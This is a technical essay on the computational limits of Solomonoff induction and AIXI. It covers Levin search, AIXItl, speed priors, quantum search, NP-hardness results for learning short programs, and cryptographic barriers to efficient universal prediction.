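Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify the models that stop, so they cannot simply be filtered out. Defining M without their contribution makes it harder to compute, and on some universal machines the result is not even limit computable. The models therefore have to stay, and their missing probability can be read either as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the first reading, and they find that the second can make an agent's expected utility somewhat easier to compute.

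The uncomputability comes mainly from having to learn which of all possible programs describes the environment, rather than from planning. Leike and Hutter show that an ordinary program can find a nearly optimal policy if the agent already knows its environment, the environment never stops, and future rewards are discounted at a computable rate.

### Approximation and convergence

The usual response to this uncomputability is to approximate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this response conflicts with a standard reply to another objection, that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. The reply is that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because for any computable source, predictors based on different machines converge with probability 1 on the true probabilities, and therefore on each other. This convergence relies on each exact mixture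 including every computable source. No computable approximation includes them all, so two approximations may disagree forever.

Suppose two people approximate the mixture on different machines, U and V, and each considers only programs of up to 100 bits. The rule that governs their environment takes 95 bits on U and 110 bits on V. With the exact mixtures, the person using V would incur about 15 extra bits of log loss while learning the rule, and both would then make the same predictions. With the 100-bit limit, only the person using U considers the rule, and the other may keep making errors however much data comes in. Raising the limit to 110 bits would include this rule but leave out others. Letting the limits grow on a computable schedule doesn't solve the problem in general, because the scheme is still a computable predictor, and for any such predictor there is a sequence it predicts badly.

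This seems decisive against anyone who gives both replies for all computable sources. A narrower claim survives, because two computable mixtures still converge on any source that both include. A defender could name a class of environments, make sure that every reasonable approximation includes it, and argue that the real environment belongs to it. But that last step is a substantive assumption about the world, which a universal method was supposed to make unnecessary.

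Approximations estimate the ideal predictor's probabilities, which converge to the true ones, but nobody can tell how far off the estimates are. Even the ideal predictor's convergence has exceptions, though their total probability is zero. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier results on sequences that pass every effective test of randomness for their source, but on which the mixture's probabilities fail to converge to the true ones.

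### Can an unreachable ideal guide practice?

Solomonoff defended his method in 1997 by arguing that it can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Unattainable ideals are often useful. No heat engine reaches the maximum efficiency that physics allows, but engineers can calculate that maximum and see how far short of it an engine falls.

Approximating M(x) from below can show that a predictor is worse than the ideal, but not that it is close to the ideal. Each approximation gives an upper bound on the number of bits the ideal would have lost on the data. If an actual predictor lost more than that, it was worse than the ideal by at least the difference. Showing that a predictor is close to the ideal would generally require a good upper bound on M(x), which no algorithm can supply in every case.

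*From AGI to ASI* calls uncomputability the "big crux" for AIXI and for the measure of intelligence based on it, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments. But the paper says that approximations of AIXI exist and, though still impractical, suggest that an agent's score can improve steadily with more computation and data. Steady improvement may well occur with particular algorithms, but limit computability doesn't guarantee it, because a limit-computable prediction can get worse for a long time before it gets better.

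According to *Solomonoff induction*, the deeper problem is that no computable approximation succeeds on all computable sources, which is the one property that made the ideal special. The ideal therefore can't be used to tell which approximation will do better in the short run. But the bound on excess log loss still holds for a mixture over any list of programs, however short, so a designer has a guarantee for the programs on the list but not for any others.

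Saarinen proposes a more modest standard, "practical optimality", which a method meets if it does nearly as well as any other on a wide range of real tasks. Approximations of Solomonoff's predictor might meet it when nobody has chosen the data to make them fail, though this is a conjecture. The diagonal argument gives it some support. A sequence as simple as 101010... can defeat a weak predictor like Laplace's rule, but a mixture over all programs up to a certain length and running time learns any sequence that one of those programs generates. An environment within those limits therefore can't produce the kind of sequence Putnam used to defeat a predictor, because a sequence that defeats the mixture needs a longer program or more time.

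## How long does the search take if programs get a time limit?

A time limit removes the problem of programs that have gone quiet, but the search can still take far too long.

### Trying every program

The simplest method runs every program of up to L bits for t steps, discards those that contradict the data, and averages the predictions of the rest. This takes on the order of 2^L × t steps. A computer that tested 10^18 strings a second would get through all the 60-bit strings in about a second. It would need roughly 40,000 years to test the approximately 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, which is only the length of about thirteen characters of text. The 120-bit strings would take it 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could search programs only about ten bits longer in the same time.

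An agent has to plan as well as predict. Hutter considered a mixture over all environment models of at most l bits that answer within t steps. Choosing one action with this mixture takes time on the order of

(number of actions)^h × (number of observations)^h × 2^l × t,

where h is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. At the lamp, which has two actions and two observations, looking 20 steps ahead multiplies the work by 4^20, or about a trillion. Hutter thought the result a poor return on the effort. In chess, the guarantee is only that the agent does at least as well as players who examine every line of play within time t, and such players are very weak.

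### Levin search

Plain enumeration gives every program the same time limit, which someone has to choose. If the limit is too low, the search misses the right program, and if it is too high, the search wastes most of its time on hopeless ones. In 1973 Leonid Levin found a way to avoid the choice. His search proceeds in phases:

1. In phase i, run each program of length L ≤ i for 2^(i−L) steps.
2. Check whether any output is a solution, which here means that it matches the data.
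3. If none is, move on to the next phase, which doubles every program's time.

In phase i, a program of length L runs for at most 2^(i−L) steps, so its share of the time is proportional to 2^-L, its weight under the simplicity prior. These weights add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases through phase i take fewer than 2^(i+1). A program of length L that needs T steps finishes in the first phase for which 2^(i−L) is at least T. The total time is therefore at most a small constant times 2^L × T.

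Suppose two programs print the data. One has 10 bits and takes a billion steps, and the other has 20 bits and takes 1,000 steps. The first would finish in phase 40 and the second finishes in phase 30, so the search stops with the longer program after about two billion steps at most. What it approximately minimises is Levin's complexity,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length + log2 of running time) among programs that print x.

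Unlike K^t(x), this measure needs no time limit fixed in advance. Halving a program's running time offsets one extra bit of length.

Kt includes only the logarithm of running time, so it can be low even when no one could run the program. Suppose a 5,000-bit program produces the list of winners from ten thousand chess positions by an exhaustive search of 10^45 steps, while a stored copy of the answers takes 15,000 bits. The running time adds only about 150 bits, so the search still scores much lower than the stored copy.

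Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor for problems whose solutions are quick to check. Suppose the best method for a class of problems takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n. That method is a program of fixed length L, so Levin search runs it along with all the others. The search therefore finishes within about 2^L × f(n) steps, plus 2^L times the number of steps needed to check the method's answer. If f(n) grows as n², so does the first term, even if nobody has discovered the method.

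Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that this kind of optimality is easy to achieve. A scheme cruder than Levin search runs the first program on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on, so the program in position k runs 2^k times slower. This scheme is as good as Levin search up to a constant, because Levin search is one of the programs on its list.

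The constant makes the search infeasible in practice. If the best method takes 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) to write down, the factor 2^L is about 10^301. Schmidhuber (2003) wrote in *The New AI* that one may view such methods as "academic exercises" showing that a result about growth rates can be irrelevant in practice.

### Making the right program shorter

The constant depends on the length of the program, so one remedy is to use a language in which useful programs are short. Schmidhuber built a variant of Levin search, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, that stores each program that has solved a task and lets later candidates call, copy or edit it. He first trained it to write k ones followed by k twos. In about 0.3 days on a personal computer, it found a program that works for every k. Within a few more days, it used parts of that solution to find a general program for the Towers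 of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The program solved every case up to 30 discs, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. A trained language model could also supply this kind of head start.

Some searches, such as Levin search and evolutionary methods, learn about a candidate program only from a score for how much of the data it reproduces. If a program has k unknown yes-or-no settings and every wrong combination scores zero, getting some of the settings right doesn't raise the score, so such a search needs about 2^k / 2 trials on average. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into a search of this kind saves at most one bit of searching, which means it at most halves the number of candidates left to score.

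The bound describes the worst case for search by score, and other methods can do better on particular problems. In one of Silva's examples, all k settings can be recovered from the first output with a few arithmetic operations per setting. His system combines search with methods that work out parts of a program from the data. It found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, drawn from a catalogue of integer sequences and from cellular automata, which are simple grid computations. Each program had to be shorter than the data and correctly predict terms the system had not seen. However, many sequences were duplicates, and the system succeeded on 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones.

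### AIXItl

Levin search doesn't carry over directly to agents, because there is no quick way to check that an action is the best one. AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, relies on mathematical proofs instead. It also doesn't enumerate environment models. The programs it runs are policies, each of which reads the history and outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward to come. The procedure is as follows:

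1. Before the first action, write out every string of l_P bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward. The standard is the program's expected reward under AIXI's own mixture.
2. Of the programs that these proofs are about, keep those with at most l bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs on the latest history for up to t steps each. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its estimate to zero.
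4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, observe the result, and repeat from step 3.

Without the proofs, a program could always get selected by attaching an enormous estimate to a worthless action. Nobody can compute the true expected reward, but in Hutter's formulation a program can approach its best achievable value from below. A program can therefore output a lower bound that a proof can confirm. Given enough time, programs with such proofs can come as close as we like to the value that AIXI achieves.

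Each action takes time on the order of 2^l × t, and the setup takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P). The setup takes far longer because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Even with proofs of only 1,000 bits, the agent has to check about 10^301 strings before its first action.

AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that its estimates are sound. This guarantee is weaker than being the best agent of a given size and speed, because a program might choose excellent actions but be unable to justify a high estimate in the time allowed, or its estimates might be sound but have no short proof. Hutter also worried that control can pass to a different program at every step, and the new one may be unable to continue the old one's plan, much as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's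 game.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter used proofs in a similar way to speed up any well-defined calculation, including those whose answers are hard to check. The starting point is a specification of the problem, which can be a very slow program. For induction, it could be the plain enumeration of all programs up to L bits for t steps each. Three processes then run side by side:

- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably compute the same function within a provable time limit.
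- The second also gets 10%, and works out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then starts again and runs the current best for 2 steps, then 4, and so on until one finishes.

For any program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time limit) + d × (time to calculate that limit) + c.

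The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Its runs double in length, so the last one may be up to twice as long as p's time limit, and the earlier ones together may take as long again. That makes four times the limit, and since the third process gets only 80% of the total time, dividing by 80% gives five. Hutter could reduce the factor to just over 4 by giving the third process more of the time.

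Schoolbook multiplication of two n-by-n matrices, for example, takes about 2n³ steps. If a method exists that takes on the order of n² log n steps and has the required proofs, Hutter's algorithm will match that growth rate even if nobody has found the method. The algorithm is also only a fixed number of bits longer than the specification. Hutter concludes that searching among much longer programs can't improve the growth rate, which is why his paper's title includes "shortest" as well as "fastest".

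The constants d and c don't depend on the input, but Hutter calls his bounds on them "tremendous". The bound on d is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the program for its time limit). The bound on c is on the order of 40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × (length of the proof)², which is more than 10^300 steps for a 1,000-bit proof. The theorem implies that if some method of induction is provably faster than enumeration, its growth rate can be achieved in principle, but it gives no reason to think such a method exists.

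### Speed priors

Another approach is to change the prior so that slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He postulated that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. To achieve this, he used the phases of Levin search and halved the weight with each phase:

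S(x) = sum over phases i of 2^-i × (sum of 2^-L over the programs that print x in phase i).

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that, up to a constant factor, this gives a program of length L and running time T a weight of 2^(-2L) / T, so length counts twice. They proposed a variant that counts length only once, with a weight of 2^(-L) / T.

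Of the earlier pair of programs, one is 10 bits long and takes a billion steps, and the other is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps. The simplicity prior favours the shorter program by 1,024 to 1, while the variant favours the faster one by about 977 to 1. Schmidhuber's prior gives the two almost equal weight.

If a fast program generates the data, a speed prior predicts almost as well as Solomonoff induction. If a program of length L prints the first n observations in T(n) steps, then by dominance the variant's total log loss is at most L + log2 T(n). For a 1,000-bit program that takes n³ steps, this bound is about 1,060 bits after a million observations, compared with 1,000 for Solomonoff induction and about 2,060 for Schmidhuber's prior. The number of wrong predictions grows at most in proportion to log n.

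| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | 2^(-2L) / T | 2^-L / T |
| Errors on a deterministic, polynomial-time sequence | Order of log n | Order of log n |
| Extra errors on a random source with efficiently computable probabilities | No useful bound known | At most the order of √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior, in general | At most exponential in n | At most doubly exponential in n |
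| Time to approximate it on a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial in n | At most exponential in n |

The running time in the table is polynomial in the number of observations, but it includes a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of the program that generates the data. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time on every sequence. Filan and colleagues prove this by adding a time limit to Putnam's argument. If such an approximation existed, it could be used to compute, also in polynomial time, a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. This is a contradiction, because the approximation should make few errors on any sequence that can be computed in polynomial time. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions.

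One way to shorten the search is to fix limits on running time and program bits in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time. It covers sources that stay within a chosen polynomial time limit and use a number of program bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of observations. After a million observations, log2 n is about 20, and there are only about a million 20-bit programs. The method has no guarantee for sources outside the chosen limits.

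Speed priors do worse in environments that have no fast program. If the fastest program needs 2^n steps to print n bits, log2 T(n) equals n, and the bound on the loss is no lower than the loss from guessing. A computer can approximate these priors, so Putnam's construction gives a sequence that actually defeats them. This sequence takes longer than polynomial time to generate, but a fixed program generates it, so Solomonoff induction learns it after a finite loss.

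Schmidhuber's version also has a problem with random environments. Any program that reproduces random data has to contain the random bits, and his prior counts each of those bits twice. Filan and colleagues suspect that his prior has no guarantee like their variant's for such data, but they left the question open.

A speed prior is therefore a real assumption about the environment, and Schmidhuber used it to make predictions about physics. If our universe is a sample from his prior, the apparently random timing of radioactive decay must come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator, and large-scale quantum computers will not work well. He acknowledged in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the first prediction conflicts with conventional physics.

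### Quantum search

Large quantum computers, if they work, could shorten the search, but the time needed would still grow exponentially. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) studies a simplified speed prior that counts only programs of the same length as the data, n bits. An ordinary computer needs on the order of n⁴ × 2^n steps to calculate this prior by enumeration. Quantum counting, which estimates how many candidates pass a test without trying each one, reduces this to n⁴ × 2^(n/2).

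Ignoring the factor n⁴, a quantum computer that performed 10^18 tests a second would cover all 100-bit programs in about a millisecond instead of 40,000 years. It would take 40,000 years to cover all 200-bit programs, because halving the exponent doubles the program length that can be searched in a given time.

The paper argues that an exponential speed-up is unlikely, because it conjectures that calculating this prior is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. It does give an exponentially faster quantum algorithm for a modified prior, but only conjectures that the modified prior predicts well. Ordinary hardware can also improve on enumeration, though by less. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2024) proved in *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems* that circuits whose size grows roughly as 2^(4L/5) can find a short description of L bits, provided someone has already built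 the right circuit for data of that size.

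## Is there a shortcut to the simplest model that fits?

Enumeration, Levin search and quantum search all take exponential time in general. A shortcut would have to run in polynomial time, and whether one could exist depends on what we require of it.

### Deciding, finding and predicting

Suppose we have a million bits of data. We might want to know whether any program of up to 3,000 bits prints them within a given time, or we might want the program itself. Or we might only want good predictions of what comes next, however we get them.

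Finding a program that fits the data shows that one exists, and by the Occam bound, a short program that fits many independent examples will probably predict well. But as Goldberg and colleagues point out, an algorithm that recognises compressible data doesn't automatically supply the program that compresses it. A predictor may also do well without finding a short program, so proofs that finding one is hard don't show that prediction is hard.

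Theorists study the yes-or-no question in two main forms. In MINKT, the minimum time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity problem, the task is to decide whether K^t(x) ≤ s, given a string x, a length s and a time t. It suits a passive predictor, which has a complete string. In Partial-MCSP, a version of the minimum circuit size problem, the input is a size s and a list of inputs, each with its correct output (0 or 1). The task is to decide whether some circuit of at most s logic gates gives the correct output for every listed input. The problem is "partial" because the list doesn't specify outputs for any other inputs.

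An agent's record is partial in the same way, because it contains only the environment's responses to the actions the agent took. In the lamp example, each input could be two bits, one for whether the lamp was lit and one for whether the agent pressed the button. If the agent always presses, the record lacks the two inputs in which it waits, and a single NOT gate that ignores the button fits the other two. We can find the smallest circuit by hand with two bits per step, but this gets harder as the number of bits grows.

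### Hiding keys in the data

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that three problems are NP-hard: Partial-MCSP, MINKT for strings with missing bits, and deciding whether a short, fast program fits a list of labelled examples. All three proofs use a randomised reduction, which translates another hard problem into the one being studied and may use random bits to do so.

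The idea behind the proofs is to make the shortest program carry a set of keys. Suppose there are five keys, each a random string of 10,000 bits, and a lock that opens for any set containing

(key 1 or key 2) and (key 2 or key 3) and (key 4 or key 5).

Keys 2 and 4 together open the lock, but no single key does. To make one example, we toss a coin and split the result into five shares, one for each key. The shares for any set of keys that opens the lock are enough to recover the result, while the shares for any other set give no information about it. We then encrypt each share so that only someone with the matching key can read it. The encrypted shares are the input, and the result of the toss is the label.

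A program that contains keys 2 and 4 can label every example and needs little more than 20,000 bits. A much shorter program can't hold enough information about any set of keys that opens the lock, so it does hardly better than guessing. We can therefore estimate how many keys the lock needs from the length of the shortest program. Finding that number is easy with five keys, but for large locks it is NP-hard even to approximate.

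The result also covers searches that accept a program somewhat longer than the shortest. It is NP-hard to tell data that some program of s bits labels perfectly from data on which every program of s × n^ε bits does barely better than chance. Here n is the number of bits in an input, and ε is a small number that shrinks slowly as n grows. This holds even if the longer programs have no time limit.

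Yet these labels are easy to predict. In Hirahara's construction, each label depends only on whether a fixed subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. A learner can treat each bit's membership in the subset as an unknown and each example as a linear equation, then solve the equations quickly by Gaussian elimination to find a rule that fits. That rule may be far longer than the shortest one, so the learner may need many more examples before it can trust the rule, but it doesn't need an exponential search.

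I think this example greatly limits what we can conclude from NP-hardness about Solomonoff-style prediction. A learner that skips the simplest model needs more data, but that may be a worthwhile trade in an environment that supplies plenty. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) lists the cases in which theorists have proved learning NP-hard. These cases restrict the form of the learner's hypothesis, its length, or the number of examples.

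### What NP-hardness still implies

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised readers of his blog, Computational Complexity, not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

Many theorists used to assume something stronger, the exponential-time hypothesis. It says that deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form has a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

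2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. For a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), so the formula gives no reason to expect a practical gain at that size. The refutation removes the support for earlier hardness results that relied on the hypothesis, including one for Partial-MCSP. Hirahara's proof doesn't use the hypothesis, so it remains valid.

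The new algorithm also does little to speed up the search for short programs that run for a long time. It leads to a general method for searching over possible solutions, but the exponent in that method's running time depends on how long it takes to check a solution. For MINKT, checking a solution includes running the program for t steps. The exponent for plain enumeration depends only on the program's length, so enumeration remains faster when t is much larger than s.

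### The open status of MINKT

For complete strings, nobody has proved that MINKT is NP-hard. In October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm for MINKT would imply P = NP. The circuit version of the problem, for complete tables, is even older. According to Hirahara, Leonid Levin reportedly delayed publishing his founding work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include it.

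One obstacle to proving NP-hardness is that a reduction has to produce strings that provably have no short description. For a formula without a solution, a deterministic reduction to the circuit problem must output a table that no small circuit computes, and theorists know very few ways to prove that a specific table has this property. Randomised reductions avoid this obstacle because a random table almost certainly needs a large circuit. But Ker-I Ko showed in 1991 that a large family of proof methods can't establish NP-hardness for learning short programs. These methods would work equally well if every program could consult the same arbitrary reference table. Hirahara's proof had to use a method outside that family.

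The evidence on whether these problems are NP-hard for complete data is mixed. Ilango, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, gave a reduction for circuits that can read from a shared table of random bits, and considers it the strongest evidence so far that the ordinary circuit problem is NP-complete. Assuming strong forms of cryptography, Mazor and Pass (2026) showed in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* that some approximate versions can't be NP-hard under reductions that translate solutions as well as yes-or-no answers. This doesn't rule out looser reductions, so the two results are compatible.

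Hirahara and Nanashima explain that proving it NP-hard to approximate K^t(x) would also prove that NP problems are hard on typical instances if they are hard on any. Whether that is true is a major open question, which may be why a proof has taken so long, but the delay isn't evidence that a fast algorithm exists.

### Why NP-hardness is hard to prove for prediction

If a learner may output any efficient predictor, long or short, then proofs of NP-hardness meet a further barrier. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008), in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, examined what would follow from such a proof. Suppose somebody could translate logical formulas into learning tasks, so that a good learner would let us solve the formulas. Each task comes with a sampler, an efficient program that uses random bits to produce questions with their labels. If one-way functions don't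 exist, we can do without the learner:

1. Take a question x whose label we want to predict.
2. Work backwards from x to random bits that make the sampler produce it. Without one-way functions, this is feasible for typical questions.
3. Run the sampler on those bits and read off the label.

If the questions determine the labels, this procedure predicts well, so it can replace the learner in the translation and solve typical formulas. The translation would then prove that one-way functions exist if typical NP problems are hard. Nobody knows how to derive one-way functions from that assumption alone, and doing so would be a breakthrough in cryptography.

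The argument covers translations that consult the learner in a fixed number of rounds, but Applebaum and colleagues couldn't rule out those with an unlimited number. The most direct translations, which turn each formula into a single learning task and ask only whether it is learnable, would even collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes extending NP that most theorists believe has infinitely many distinct levels.

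Hirahara's theorem avoids the barrier by limiting the length of the learner's program. He estimates that it comes fairly close to settling the question about typical instances, which it would do if its factor of n^ε were 1.01 × n. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) went further and proved NP-hardness for one form of learning that allows any efficient hypothesis. But they had to assume that a strong way of scrambling programs exists and that an unproved hypothesis about the lengths of logical proofs is true.

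Even an unconditional proof would concern only the worst cases. A learner's data usually come from some random source, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) identifies this as the main reason NP-hardness has been so difficult to connect with learning. A problem can be NP-hard because of rare instances that the source almost never produces. K^t is unusual because its worst-case hardness can imply a form of hardness on random inputs. Liu, Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite a 2018 result of this kind by Hirahara. Under a further assumption, if no efficient algorithm can approximate K^t on every input, then any efficient algorithm that never gives a wrong answer must fail to answer on a noticeable share of random inputs. But predictors are allowed to give wrong answers, so this doesn't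 show that prediction is hard.

### A good predictor would break cryptography

Cryptography provides a more direct argument about typical cases. A pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the rule quickly, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a table of random bits, even if the test can look up any entries it chooses. As an environment, it returns one bit for each of the agent's queries. Its program is short because it contains only the code for the rule and the key.

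Suppose that some efficient learner could predict every environment with a short, fast program, if only slightly better than chance. Goldberg and colleagues show how to turn it into a test that the definition forbids. The test receives a box that contains either the pseudorandom function with a random key or a truly random table:

1. Pick a fresh question at random, look up the answer in the box, and keep it from the learner.
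2. Let the learner see the box's answers to other random questions, as many as it needs.
3. Ask the learner to predict the answer to the fresh question.
4. If the prediction is correct, guess that the box contains the pseudorandom function. Otherwise, guess that it contains the random table.

If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the environment has a short program, so the learner is right more than half the time, perhaps 51%. If the box contains a random table, the other answers carry no information about the fresh one, so the learner is right half the time unless it has already seen the fresh question. With 128-bit questions and a million examples, the chance of that is about 1 in 10^32. So the test distinguishes the two boxes with an advantage of one percentage point, but for a secure function the advantage must be smaller than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of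 the key.

If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every environment that has a short, fast program. These functions can be built from any one-way function, so the same conclusion holds if even a single one-way function exists.

The argument makes no assumption about how the learner works, so it applies to program search, neural networks and methods nobody has thought of yet. Letting an agent choose its own questions doesn't help, because the test can pass them on to the box. Lowering the standard from near-perfect prediction to a slight advantage over guessing, or from every key to an average one, wouldn't help either. The argument's only unproved premise is that one-way functions exist.

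### A generator with a 128-bit key

A short program can be hard to learn, and pseudorandom generators are an especially clear example. Suppose a 2,000-bit generator stretches a 128-bit key into a million bits. Any output has a program of about 2,128 bits, so by the error bound, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 2,128 bits over the whole sequence. It soon predicts almost every bit correctly.

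A practical learner that tried every key would have to test about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, which would take about 11 trillion years on a computer that tested 10^18 a second. It would take this long even if the learner already knew the generator's code, so the difficulty comes from the 128 unknown bits of the key.

The same generator shows that MINKT has no polynomial-time algorithm if one-way functions exist. The generator's million-bit output has a program of at most 3,000 bits that runs as fast as the generator. A random million-bit string almost certainly has no such program, because there are far fewer programs that short than million-bit strings. A polynomial-time algorithm for MINKT could therefore distinguish the two, which no efficient test can do.

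Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, worked out what the best efficient model of such a generator looks like. Let D be the distribution of the generator's n-bit output when the key is random, and U the uniform distribution, which gives every n-bit string the same probability. The two are far apart. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence is n minus the length of the key, here 999,872 bits, because a predictor with unlimited time would lose only 128 bits on average while coin tossing loses a million. Now take any efficient model μ that does at least as well as U at predicting the generator. Fortnow proves that μ must itself be almost uniform. His proof uses the score

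score(x) = log2(1/μ(x)) − n,

the number of bits by which the model's loss on x exceeds that of coin tossing.

1. On the generator's output, the average score is at most zero, since μ does at least as well as U there.
2. On truly random strings, the average score equals the divergence of U from μ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if μ is exactly uniform.
3. The score is quick to compute, so if the two averages differed noticeably, the score would be an efficient test for telling the generator's output from random strings. No such test exists, so the averages are almost equal.
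4. The average on random strings is therefore almost zero as well, and μ is almost uniform.

Step 3 requires an upper limit on the score, so the model must not give any string an extremely small probability. Fortnow argues that neural networks satisfy this condition because the formula for their output probabilities never gives zero, and ordinary weights keep the probabilities from getting too small. Even without this condition, he proves that μ and U are nearly indistinguishable by the usual measure of statistical distance. The theorem describes what happens as keys and outputs grow, so the 128-bit case is only an illustration.

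The theorem also covers learners, because a program that efficiently predicts the next bit from the output so far defines a model of this kind. In such an environment, an efficient learner can't predict noticeably better than chance, while Solomonoff induction comes to predict every bit with near certainty.

But the key must be random and unknown when someone builds the model, because a model that happened to contain the right key would predict that one output perfectly. Fortnow describes a related case in which a good efficient model exists but no efficient learner can find it. Suppose an environment uses a cipher such as AES with one fixed key, and repeatedly shows a scrambled block followed by the original. A model with the key built in can predict each original block by unscrambling the block before it. A learner that could find such a model from examples would have broken the cipher.

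### Do natural environments hide keys?

An agent that observes internet traffic sees encrypted messages, which have short explanations that are designed to be hidden from it. This may do little harm. Suppose the lamp also changes colour at every step, according to a pseudorandom generator with a secret key. An efficient learner can still discover what the button does and treat the colour as a coin toss. It loses one bit per step on the colour and almost nothing on the rest. The colour matters only if the agent's reward depends on predicting it, for example if it gets a point for each correct guess. The ideal agent would then soon earn nearly every point, and an efficient one about half.

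Fortnow thinks machine learning handles much of the world's complexity in this way. Events with complicated causes may follow rules, but a model limited to efficient calculations has to represent them by probabilities. He compares this to Laplace's view of probability as a way to compensate for not knowing causes. The theorem supports the comparison only for cryptographic generators, and extending the theorem to weather or language is an analogy.

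The usual reply to the cryptographic argument is that practical learners face narrower tasks. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the impossibility result rules out a guarantee for all efficient programs. The learning algorithms in actual use aren't known to have any such guarantee, so their success doesn't contradict the result. More restricted classes of environment are more likely to have efficient learning algorithms, and finite-state environments are an obvious candidate.

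Recent progress makes this reply more convincing. Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world in which we get most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography stays secure. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that we are running out of real-world problems that need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. For example, AI systems now find proofs of important theorems, which he had not expected so soon. This progress would be very surprising if the structure in most useful problems were as well hidden as a cipher's key.

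However, the successes come from problems in which somebody found structure, and they don't show how much structure remains hidden elsewhere. By definition, no efficient test can tell a good pseudorandom process from noise, so we can't estimate how common such processes are by examining data. If Schmidhuber is right that a short program determines when radioactive atoms decay, and if that program is a cryptographically strong generator, no efficient analysis of the decay times alone could reveal it.

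## Under what assumptions would universal prediction be efficient?

If one-way functions don't exist, the cryptographic argument against an efficient universal predictor fails, and much of what Solomonoff induction can do in theory becomes possible in polynomial time.

### Heuristica and Pessiland

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are and in whether secure cryptography exists. Nobody has yet proved which one we live in. In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but every NP problem has an efficient algorithm that works on almost all inputs, so hard instances exist but are difficult to find. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard even on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions. The name reflects the fact that people there can neither solve these problems efficiently nor use them to keep secrets.

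Pessiland would be good for learners, though. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) calls it "a wonderland for machine learning" and suggests renaming it Learnabilica.

### Universal extrapolation

The predictor behind this claim goes back to Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin, who suggested it in 1990 under the name "universal extrapolation" but published neither an exact statement nor a proof. It starts from a function that is easy to compute: take t random bits, run them as a program on the universal machine for t steps, and return whatever comes out. Write Q^t(x) for the probability that x comes out. Q^t is a time-limited version of the simplicity prior, because the random bits still begin with any particular program of L bits with a probability of 2^-L. To predict what follows a history x:

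1. Find a random program whose output begins with x.
2. Look at the symbol that its output contains right after x.
3. Report that symbol as the prediction.

Step 1 amounts to inverting the function. If there are no one-way functions, every easily computed function has an efficient inverter that works on typical outputs and can sample almost uniformly from the inputs that produce a given output. The reported symbol is then a sample from the Bayesian prediction under Q^t.

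The error bound for the exact mixture also holds with a time limit. If an s-bit program generates the data within that limit, the total excess log loss is on the order of s bits, however long the sequence.

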